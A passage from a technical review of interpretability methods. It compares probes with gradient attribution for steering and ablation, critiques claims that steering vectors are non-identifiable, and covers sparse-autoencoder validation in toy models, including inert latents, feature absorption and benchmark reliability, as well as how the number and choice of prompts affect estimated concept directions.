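A linear probe can predict an intervention's effect in the output's units, but a correlation or a rank test cannot. Guo and colleagues regress the output on a latent's reading, which is the projection of the final-position activation onto $d_j$. They then multiply the resulting coefficient by the edit's average effect on that reading to get the probe-implied change, $\rho$. Theorem 1 splits the difference between $\rho$ and $\alpha$ into three terms.

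The proof takes a few lines. Let $\gamma$ be the average gradient. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

$$\alpha = \bar u^\top \gamma + e,$$

where $e$ measures how the edit and the gradient vary together across prompts. Next, let $b$ be the slope from a least-squares fit of the output to all of $H$. Let $v$ be the average change in the whole activation that accompanies, in the observed data, the change that the edit makes to the probe's reading. This is the pattern that belongs to the probe, in Haufe and colleagues' sense. Then $\rho = v^\top b$, and subtracting gives

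$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{v^\top(b - \gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)^\top \gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{e}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}.$$

In the astronomy example only the omitted-variable term is non-zero. A probe that reads $x_1$ finds that the output rises by one whenever $x_1$ does, so it predicts an effect of $\rho = 1$. The edit is $\bar u = (1,0)$ and the gradient is $\gamma = (0,1)$, so the true effect is $\alpha = 0$. In the data an increase in $x_1$ always came with an equal increase in $x_2$, which makes $v = (1,1)$, and

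$$(v - \bar u)^\top\gamma = (0,1)\cdot(0,1) = 1.$$

Steering raises astronomy without changing formality, but the probe's coefficient includes the effect of both. The same error can occur across token positions. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no change from ablating a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, even if the model depends heavily on that latent.

The Stein residual comes from curvature. Let $H$ be $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and let $F(x) = x^3$. The line through the two observed points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both of them. For an edit of $+1$, the probe therefore implies a change of 1, while the attribution is 3. Proposition 1 does not apply here because $V$ is the whole number line, but the data still don't determine the slope of $F$, since $F(x) = x$ fits them equally well.

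There is one favourable case. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with variation in every direction, an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein implies that

$$\gamma = \Sigma_H^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(H, F(H)),$$

with $\Sigma_H$ the covariance of $H$. Regressing the output on the whole activation then recovers the average gradient exactly, so passive observation does reveal the average effect of a small steering edit. The researcher would need more prompts than $H$ has dimensions, however. A probe on a single latent would still have an omitted-variable term. And if activations really are sums of a few directions, as the case for sparse autoencoders supposes, they are unlikely to be Gaussian.

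The edit-gradient covariance is zero for steering but not for ablation, which makes larger edits on prompts where the latent fires strongly. Suppose $H$ is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and $F(x) = x^2/4$. Setting $H$ to zero changes nothing on the first half. On the second half, the edit is $-2$ and the slope is 1, so the first-order effect is $-2$ and the attribution averages $-1$ over all prompts. The probe's slope is $1/2$ and the mean edit is $-1$, so $\rho = -1/2$.

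Guo and colleagues use this example to isolate the covariance term, but it also shows a weakness of attribution. The ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, so its average effect is $-1/2$. The probe is exactly right, but the attribution is twice too large because the slope flattens out on the way to zero. An attribution describes only the start of an intervention, and experiments are needed to show how far that description holds.

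### Four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one published autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, identifying who received an object in a story, and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others for evaluation. Their main selection method was FDFI, a feature-importance score that accounts for correlations between latents but uses only observed activations and outputs.

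The table gives the main results. The effects in the last four rows are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient, median | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations with the sign predicted correctly, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations with the sign predicted correctly, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
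| Mean absolute error for ablations, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Mean absolute error for ablations, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Extra effect of attribution-selected sets over class-mean-difference sets | 0.331 | −0.005 | 1.795 | 0.236 |
| Extra effect of attribution-selected sets over FDFI sets | 0.290 | −0.209 | 1.380 | 0.206 |

In the first row, which concerns steering, the probe coefficient overstated the first-order effect by a factor of 20 to 35 for a typical latent chosen by FDFI. The choice of FDFI does not explain this gap, because when Guo and colleagues instead took the ten latents per task with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficients were about 130 to 400 times the measured steering effects. Noise does not explain it either. In a simulation where the true coefficient equalled the attribution and only sampling error separated them, the median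 ratio was 7 to 23 percent.

The evidence on signs is weaker for steering. The coefficient and the attribution had opposite signs for 22 to 36 percent of the FDFI latents, but noise alone produced more disagreement in the simulation. Among the 141 cases in which both were reliably different from zero, 27 had opposite signs, so a probe can get the direction of an effect wrong, though it usually didn't.

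Attribution matched small-step steering almost perfectly, with a median ratio between 1.000 and 1.001. This is close to a check on the arithmetic, since a derivative is the limit of such small steps, and these steps changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent. Larger steps are more informative. The attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24 percent of the FDFI latents when the step was as large as a latent's maximum activation, and for 65 to 74 percent when it was five times as large. Gradients at the starting point therefore cannot reliably predict the effects of strong steering.

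Ablation is a better test, because it removes a latent's whole contribution instead of nudging it. The gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of the ablations that had any effect, against 17 to 35 percent for the probe. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of exactly zero as a wrong sign, which helps explain why the probe scored below chance: it read only the final position, where many latents were silent. Among the 331 latent-task pairs where both the probe-implied change and the attribution were non-negligible, their counts imply that the two had the same sign in 217, or about two-thirds. Much of the gap between the gradient and the probe therefore comes from latents that were silent at the final position. The gradient's errors in predicting the size of the effect were still much smaller on every model. Probes that averaged over positions rarely had this problem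 with silent latents, but they still overstated the attribution.

The gap also affects which latents a researcher would choose. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each score ranked the latent with the strongest steering response first. With steps of one standard deviation, attribution did so in all 28, FDFI in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2, while random choice would average about 3. Attribution succeeded in 16 at the maximum activation and in only 5 at five times the maximum.

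They then selected sets of up to ten latents on one part of the data and ablated them on another. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. Class-mean-difference selection picks the latents whose activation differs most between the prompts with the highest and lowest answer probabilities. Attribution sets had larger effects than these sets in 24 of 28 combinations, but the advantage was about zero on Gemma-2-2B and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the five comparisons. The interval for attribution's advantage over FDFI included zero even without a correction.

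The design of these comparisons also favours attribution, which selected the sets with the largest predicted effect on the answer's log-probability, the same effect the test measured. Guo and colleagues also specified the comparison after seeing their aggregate results. It supports using gradients to find latents that matter for a given output, but gives less reason to abandon simple differences in means as a first filter.

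### From behaviour back to a direction

If the researcher steers the model with a vector and gets more astronomy, this doesn't establish that the vector is the model's astronomy direction. Let $g$ be the gradient of her chosen output on one prompt, at one position in GPT-2 small. To first order, two steering vectors $v$ and $v'$ have the same effect whenever $g^\top v = g^\top v'$. This is one equation in 768 unknowns, so the vectors with the same effect form a 767-dimensional space. Each further prompt or output adds at most one equation, so she would need at least 768 independent measurements to narrow the candidates to one vector.

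These vectors can point in very different directions. One can choose 768 perpendicular axes so that $g$ makes the same angle with each. A vector along any of these axes then has the same first-order effect as a vector along $g$ if it is $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ times as long. The vector along $g$ is the shortest one with this effect, but that doesn't make it the true direction. Which vector is shortest depends on the units of the coordinates. Probe weights have the same problem.

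Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that infinitely many vectors have the same effect on all the outputs. They approximate the change in the model's logits (its scores for every possible next token) from adding a steering vector $v$ as $J v$, where the Jacobian $J$ is a matrix with one gradient per token. If $v_0$ is in the null space of $J$, meaning $J v_0 = 0$, then adding it to $v$ doesn't alter this approximation, since $J(v + v_0) = Jv$.

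The algebra is correct, but the conclusion requires a suitable null space. The Jacobian differs between prompts, and Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they match on every prompt. So $v_0$ must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian, and this shared space can only shrink as prompts are added. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied across 200 prompts, not the shared null space, and found almost no variation in most directions. With one activation per prompt, the activations could have varied in at most 199 independent directions, regardless of how the model responds to changes in the others. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that the low-variation directions match the null space. Proposition 1 shows that the model may respond strongly or not at all to changes along a direction in which the observed activations never vary.

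Their main experiment tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts and added a random perpendicular vector to it. They then used trait classifiers to compare text steered with $v$ to text steered with the sum. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. But in a later test, on prompts like those used to make the vector, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

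Venkatesh and Kurapath also found that the logits moved a great deal when they added a perpendicular vector as long as $v$. The logits moved 85 to 105 percent as far as steering with $v$ had originally moved them in Qwen, and 54 to 84 percent as far in Llama. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. The perpendicular addition did move the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector, which Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change $\sqrt 2$ times as large as adding one, so length alone would predict a ratio of 0.71 between the two distances. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

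They also compared $v$ with the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts. The cosine similarities ranged from $-0.54$ to $0.32$, yet steering with the two vectors gave trait scores that differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, and the comparison has no unsteered baseline to rule this out.

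The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one in the title. Many different vectors can produce similar scores for a trait while changing the rest of the output in different ways. This undermines the inference from "steering with $v$ makes the text more formal" to "$v$ is the model's formality direction". Comparing vectors on several measures may be a partial remedy, since vectors that match on one measure may differ on others.

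### Effects and meanings

Even if a researcher knew a direction exactly, she might not be able to tell which concepts it contains. Suppose a two-dimensional activation space has astronomy along $(1,0)$, formality along $(0,1)$ and textbook prose along $(1,1)$. If two activations differ by $(1,1)$, the second text may be both more formal and more about astronomy, or it may be more like a textbook. Whenever concepts outnumber dimensions, as they do under superposition, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. A sparse autoencoder would select the textbook interpretation because it uses fewer latents, but Joshi and colleagues point out that finding a sparse description doesn't establish that it is the only one.

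Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, base a theory of why steering is unreliable on this ambiguity. They prove that the same observed difference between two activations can come from different mixtures of concepts, and that the same steering vector can have opposite effects on those mixtures. To test the idea, they measured how strongly they had to steer Gemma-2B-IT on each prompt before a language-model judge found the target concept in the output. They also computed the difference between each prompt's activation and the activation of a version of the prompt that asked for the concept. Prompts with more similar difference vectors did not require more similar steering strengths (correlation $-0.034$).

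A correlation near zero is consistent with the theory, but it would also be consistent with a noisy judge or a threshold that depends on other features of the prompt. This ambiguity is only about what can be inferred from the difference vector. For a given model and prompt, the activation and the steering vector determine the effect, and a gradient gives a first-order estimate of its size.

The gradient still doesn't show what a latent represents. Suppose a latent has a large positive attribution for the answer "Turkish". It might represent Turkey, languages in general, or words that end in "-ish", or it might raise the probability of whichever answer is already most likely. Each of these could produce the same attribution, because attribution measures an effect on one chosen output. Guo and colleagues likewise do not treat attribution as evidence that a latent is necessary or sufficient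 for a behaviour, or that it is the only mechanism behind that behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers cannot determine a feature's meaning precisely from either of the usual kinds of evidence, written descriptions that predict when the feature fires or interventions. They cite work in which such descriptions scored well even on random structure. Both kinds of evidence leave an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Researchers can shrink the class with further tests or with assumptions about how the data arose.

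Joshi and colleagues' example, the sparse shift autoencoder, takes the second approach. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that varied, except for their order and scale. The guarantee covers only concepts that vary separately somewhere in the pairs.

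## Tests in toy models where the true direction is known

When the true directions in a toy model are known, a researcher can run correlational and causal tests on the same latent and see where the results differ. Bal did this before turning to GPT-2 small, where prompts had to serve as a proxy for the ground truth.

### Thirty-two features in eight dimensions

Bal's model follows a design that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. An input $x$ is a list of 32 numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability 0.95 and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list to eight numbers and tries to restore it:

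$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The true direction of feature $i$ is column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$. During training, Bal gave errors on later features less weight. The trained model represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten, whose columns shrank almost to zero.

Bal then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations. Each feature is matched to the latent whose decoder vector has the largest absolute cosine similarity with $W_i$, and it counts as recovered if that similarity is at least 0.90.

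The causal tests compared a good autoencoder, which kept four latents active per input, with a degraded one, which kept thirteen. An average input has only 1.6 active features, and thirteen vectors are more than enough to rebuild a point in eight dimensions whether or not they line up with the features. Over three training runs, the degraded autoencoders had a reconstruction error 34 times smaller than the good ones, even though they recovered only 11 percent of the 22 features and the good ones recovered all of them.

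### Fired fraction and specificity

Bal's cheapest check needs no intervention. Take $N$ inputs on which feature $i$ is present, with activations $h_1, \dots, h_N$, and let $z_j(h_n)$ be the value of latent $j$ on the $n$-th. The fired fraction is

$$\text{fired fraction}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|z_j(h_n)| > \epsilon\,\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it is not, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny threshold. Bal used 500 inputs per feature, each with no other feature active, and called a match causally inert if its fired fraction was exactly zero.

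For the ablation test, Bal took the same inputs, set latent $j$ to zero, and passed the reconstruction through the toy model's output stage. If $\hat x$ is the output before the ablation and $\hat x'$ the output after it, the ablation specificity is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat x_i - \hat x'_i\right]}{\frac{1}{31}\sum_{m \neq i}\mathbb{E}\left|\hat x_m - \hat x'_m\right|}.$$

The numerator is the drop in the target feature, and the denominator is the average amount the other 31 features changed. Steering specificity is the same kind of ratio for the reverse experiment, where Bal started from inputs without the feature, set the latent to a fixed value and measured how much the feature rose.

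A high specificity can still come with sizable side effects, because the denominator is an average over the 31 other features. An ablation that moved the target and one other feature equally, and nothing else, would score 31. In Bal's final run, the median ablation specificity in the good dictionary was 134, so the side effects added up to about a quarter (31/134) of the effect on the target. In the degraded dictionary the median was 68, so the side effects added up to nearly half.

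### How many matches were inert

Bal writes in the abstract that up to 77 percent of the features that pass the recovery bar in a degraded dictionary are causally inert. The paper's counts do not support this. The 77 percent is 17 of 22 matched pairs, and every feature is paired with a latent, however poor the match. Dictionaries of this kind recovered on average only two or three of the 22 features, so most of the 17 inert matches must have fallen below the bar. Bal names only one above it, feature 20, with a cosine of 0.92. The rest failed the correlational test too, so the two tests agree on them.

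Bal later repeated the experiment with a pipeline that fixed the order of every arithmetic operation, so that anyone could reproduce the results exactly. This run supports a smaller claim:

| | Good dictionary | Degraded dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered (cosine at least 0.90) | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered features whose latent never fired | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Cosines of those matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |
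| Correlation of cosine with log ablation specificity, among latents that fired | 0.86 | 0.47 |

A stricter bar would not remove the inert matches, since both of those in the good dictionary would pass even at 0.999. The rates are very uncertain, however, because each dictionary comes from one training run and the inert counts differ by a single feature.

The degraded dictionary recovered two or three features in the first experiment and 18 in the second. Bal attributes the new counts to training that converged on different weights. But the three original runs had differed from one another by only one or two features, so the experiments probably differed in some other way too.

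### One axis, two features

All five inert matches in the re-run have the same cause, which Bal traced to the toy model's weights. Features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of $-0.9998$. In superposition, this arrangement causes little error because the two features interfere only when both occur, which happens on 0.25 percent of inputs. Suppose feature 1 has unit direction $u$, feature 8 has direction $-u$, and the bias is zero. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 0.7, then $h = 0.7u$, and the model outputs 0.7 for feature 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.7) = 0$ for feature 8. If only feature 8 is present, the outputs swap.

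Latent 78 in the good dictionary has a decoder vector along $u$. It fired on every input with feature 1, and its ablation specificity for that feature was 535. On inputs with feature 8, the encoder's score for latent 78 is negative, so the latent stays at zero. Its absolute cosine with feature 8 is still 0.9997, because feature 8 points in almost exactly the opposite direction and absolute cosine ignores sign. Latent 22 showed the same pattern with features 0 and 5.

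Ablating latent 78 on an input with feature 8 does nothing, because the latent is already at zero. Steering works if the researcher forces the latent to a negative value, which adds a multiple of $-u$ to the activation and raises the output for feature 8 with a specificity of 310. Bal therefore distinguishes two kinds of inertness. A latent is read-inert for a feature if it never fires when the feature is present, so it can't be used to monitor the feature. It is write-inert if pushing it up or down doesn't change the output for the feature. All five inert matches were read-inert but not write-inert, with steering specificities between 143 and 310.

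An error in Bal's first steering code had hidden the difference. The code always pushed the matched latent in the positive direction. For a feature on the negative side of the axis, this drives the output below zero, where the ReLU cuts it off, so the measured effect is exactly 0. A test on a small model with a known answer exposed the mistake. Bal then made the sign of the match a required input to the steering function. The same mistake is easy to make in a real model, because absolute cosine discards the sign, and anyone who selects latents by it must recover the sign before steering.

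The successful steering is limited evidence about latent 78. The encoder can never give this latent a negative value, so the intervention uses only its decoder vector, and any other vector along $-u$ would have worked as well.

The reconstruction error casts doubt on Bal's conclusion that the dictionary learned a single latent for each shared axis and that better training cannot remove the problem. Feature 8 is present on 5 percent of inputs, and its mean square when present is 1/3. If $W_8$ has length about 1, failing to reconstruct feature 8 would add about 0.017 to the squared error, and failing on feature 5 as well would bring the total to 0.033. The four-latent autoencoders in the earlier runs had an average error of only 0.011, so other latents probably reconstruct most of features 5 and 8. One of them may point along $-u$, with an absolute cosine just below that of latent 78. If so,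 the problem would come from the matching rule, which passed over a latent that detects feature 8, rather than from the dictionary.

Other matching methods would treat this case differently. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses the signed cosine, which makes latent 78 the worst possible match for feature 8. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) ignores the sign but allows each latent only one feature. Bal deliberately let features share a latent so that such collisions would show up in the results.

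### Four levels of validation

Bal arranges the tests as a ladder of increasing causal strength. The table applies it to latent 78.

| Level | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Feature 1 | Feature 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The decoder vector lies along the feature's axis | Whether the latent ever fires | Above 0.90 | 0.9997, opposite sign |
| Fired fraction | The latent fires when the feature is present | Whether it also fires on other things | 1 | 0 |
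| Ablation specificity | Removing the latent lowers this feature more than others | Whether steering works | 535 | 0 |
| Steering specificity | Pushing along the latent's direction raises this feature more than others | Whether the latent detects the feature | Not reported | 310 |

Feature 8 fails the second and third levels but passes the fourth, so passing a higher level does not imply passing the lower ones. The tests are better read as separate requirements, with the second and third needed for monitoring a feature and the fourth for steering. The second level isn't causal either, because it only observes whether the latent fires. It is useful mainly as a filter that takes little compute, since one pass through the encoder would have caught all five inert matches.

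A latent can also pass the second level but have no visible effect on the output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages whose grammars they had written, so they knew what each input contained but not how the model encoded it. In a language of arithmetic expressions, they found a latent that fired exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the sequence. They fixed it at zero, at its largest observed magnitude and at the negative of that. In the examples they report, the model still produced the correct number of expressions every time, from one to eight. A latent for adjectives in a simplified English also had essentially no effect at any setting. Bal's latent 78 is the opposite case, because it gives control over feature 8 without tracking it.

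### Feature absorption

A latent can also fail to fire on some of the inputs where its concept is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". They call it feature absorption. Their toy model has four perpendicular features of length 1 in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then made one change, letting a "child" feature $c$, present on 5 percent of inputs, occur only together with a "parent" feature $p$, present on 25 percent. The parent's latent kept a perfect decoder vector but stopped firing whenever the child was present. The child's latent fired instead, with a decoder vector along $p + c$.

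The cause is the penalty for using latents. Chanin and colleagues prove this with a family of autoencoders that absorb to a degree $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child's latent | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

On an input $p + c$, the parent's latent takes the value $1 - \delta$ and the child's latent takes the value 1. The reconstruction is

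$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. But the latents' values add up to $2 - \delta$, so the penalty falls as absorption grows. With the toy model's frequencies, the average penalty for the two latents is $0.05(2-\delta) + 0.20$. It drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Training therefore favours absorption even though the result is a worse detector of the parent feature.

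The parent's latent has a cosine of 1 with the true direction and fires on 80 percent of the inputs that contain the feature. It would not count as inert under Bal's definition, which requires a fired fraction of exactly zero. Bal's test inputs would not reveal the problem either, because they contain one feature at a time and the parent's latent works perfectly when the child is absent. The fired fraction also depends on the mix of inputs. If astronomy were the parent and telescopes the child, our researcher could get any value from 0 to 1 by changing how many of her astronomy sentences mention a telescope.

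Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary a little, its latent still fired alongside the child feature, but at 0.22 instead of 1, and it did not fire when the parent was weaker than usual. Recording how strongly the latent fires is more informative than recording only whether it fires, which would count 0.22 as a success.

The same pattern appears in real autoencoders. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which detects the word "short", fires instead. Latent 1085's cosine similarity with a probe for "starts with S" is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction. Ablating latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter.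 After the researchers removed the probe direction from its decoder vector, ablating the latent had no significant effect. This experiment and the absorption rate that Chanin and colleagues compute both rely on ablation, although Bal describes the detection of absorption in real models as correlational.

Features can contaminate one another without such a strict hierarchy. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), latents picked up a positive component of features that tended to occur with their own and a negative component of features that tended not to. A different training objective can help. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the activation from its first few latents alone, from its first few dozen alone, and so on. This gives general concepts their own latents, and on a toy hierarchy it recovered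 the true features where a standard autoencoder absorbed them.

### Larger synthetic benchmarks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a much larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features were arranged in hierarchies, and they had correlations and widely varying frequencies. Decoder vectors were scored by the average absolute cosine of the one-to-one matches. Firing was scored by F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best autoencoders reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained with the true labels reached 0.97. The activations were built as sums of linear directions, so the gap cannot come from a failure of the linear representation hypothesis.

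Known truth also makes it possible to test the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these synthetic activations and added a perfect one, with the true directions as its decoder and the true feature values as its latents. He then ran three standard benchmark scores on all of them:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents and measures its accuracy, so it is correlational. Its rank correlation with the decoder score was between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features that the autoencoders could be expected to learn.
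- Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents that most damage a probe for one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts survive. At the standard setting, its correlation with the decoder score was $-0.03$.
- Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on data where two concepts always occur together, then ablates the latents for the unwanted one. At the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one.

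The correlational score did best and the two scores based on ablation did badly. Both ablation scores measure damage to a probe, and these synthetic activations don't come from a model, so the result doesn't directly compare correlational and causal tests of a model. But it does show that adding an intervention to a benchmark doesn't make the benchmark valid. Sparse probing also had a weakness. At one common setting, nearly every trained autoencoder detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, although their decoder scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

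### From toy rates to real models

Failure rates in synthetic data depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the data. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When features varied in frequency, as they do in language, three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them, though they explained 71 percent of the variance in the activations. The features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three almost none.

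Active features also add noise to readings of other directions. The squared cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$, so with 20 active features of equal strength in 100 dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$ times a feature's strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's setup has about 34 active features in 768 dimensions, which gives 0.21. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for GPT-2 small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they cannot set the number of features, their correlations or the depth of the hierarchy to match a real model, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to simulate.

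There is also direct evidence that real dictionaries don't handle opposite directions the way Bal describes. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens in autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma. Most of the very frequent ones came in opposite pairs, with one latent for each side of an axis, so a signed match would find a latent for either side. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that an optimal autoencoder with non-negative latents represents a one-dimensional variable with two opposite latents if the variable is usually active, and with one if it is zero more than half the time. Sun and colleagues' finding therefore may not extend to rare concepts, the kind researchers usually look for.

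Some newer designs avoid the issue by letting latents take negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate thresholds for positive and negative evidence along one decoder direction. Signed latents suit concepts that are natural opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment. The paired features in Bal's model are unrelated, so a signed latent would detect both but need two separate labels, one for each sign.

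## How the choice and number of prompts change the direction

Outside toy models, a researcher's estimate of a concept direction can be wrong because of sampling error, which comes from the particular prompts she happened to collect, or bias, which comes from the kind of prompts she uses. Collecting more prompts of the same kind reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

### Sampling error and bias

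Let $\delta$ be the difference in means that an unlimited number of clean prompts would give, and let $D$ be its length. Suppose that within each group, activations scatter around their mean independently in each of $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation $s$. The average of $n$ prompts has a variance of $s^2/n$ in each dimension, so the difference between two such averages, which estimates $\delta$, has a variance of $2s^2/n$. The squared length of the error in this estimate is a sum over all $d$ dimensions, so it averages $2ds^2/n$.

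In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to $\delta$. The estimate is therefore roughly the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are $\delta$ and the error, and its expected cosine similarity with the truth is about

$$\cos \approx \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 2ds^2/n}}.$$

GPT-2 small has $d = 768$. If $D = 10s$, the two groups hardly overlap along $\delta$, so anyone who knew the direction could easily tell them apart. Yet an estimate from eight prompts per group has a cosine of only 0.59 with $\delta$, and reaching 0.95 takes 150 prompts per group.

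If a confound, such as formality, also shifts the difference in means by a vector of length $B$ perpendicular to $\delta$, the term under the root becomes $D^2 + B^2 + 2ds^2/n$. Only the last part shrinks as $n$ grows. The table compares prompts without a confound to prompts whose confound is as large as the concept ($B = D$). It also gives the cosine between two estimates from separate sets of prompts, which a researcher can measure without knowing the true direction.

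| Prompts per group | Clean: cosine with truth | Clean: cosine between two estimates | Confounded: cosine with truth | Confounded: cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

At every sample size, the estimates agree more closely when the confound is present, because they share the same bias. Agreement between estimates therefore measures only sampling error.

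The formula assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so $ds^2$ should be replaced by the total variance over all dimensions. If a few directions carry most of that variance, the error also differs more from one set of prompts to the next, and it may not be perpendicular to $\delta$. The formula also assumes independent prompts. Sentences built from one template, like those in Bal's audit of GPT-2 small, are too similar to count as independent samples of what people write about astronomy.

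### How quickly estimates settle

Braun measured how quickly the direction stabilises as prompt pairs are added in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a large one later. For each question, he made one prompt ending in the answer that fits the behaviour and another ending in the answer that doesn't, then took the difference between their activations at the answer token. He averaged 500 of these differences to get a reference vector and compared it with averages over smaller random subsets. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

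The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates the cosines. Let $T$ be the total variance of the paired differences. The expected cosine between the reference and a subset of $n$ pairs is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + T/500}{D^2 + T/n}}.$$

If the pairs shared no direction ($D = 0$), 150 of them would still give a cosine of $\sqrt{150/500} = 0.55$. For a measured cosine of 0.95, however, the correction is small. Solving for $T$ gives about $24D^2$, which implies that the 150-pair vector has a cosine of 0.93 with the vector that unlimited pairs would produce. So 150 pairs estimate the average for that kind of prompt fairly well.

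The number of pairs needed differs between behaviours. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, a single difference was about twice as long as the average vector, and for the hardest it was more than four times as long. This ratio is larger when the individual differences point in different directions and so cancel when averaged. Under the same approximation, about 28 pairs are needed to reach a cosine of 0.95 when the ratio is two, and about 140 when it is four. Researchers can compute the ratio from their own data before deciding whether to collect more.

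A direction that settles quickly can also be a bad sign. Braun put an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour before each question and read the activation before any answer. With this method, ten pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets. But he wrote the instructions for each dataset rather than each question, so their other effects on the activations were likely to recur across pairs, and averaging preserves recurring effects.

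### Other kinds of prompt

A feature's apparent meaning depends on the text researchers examine. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to share a clear theme, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different theme for the same neuron.

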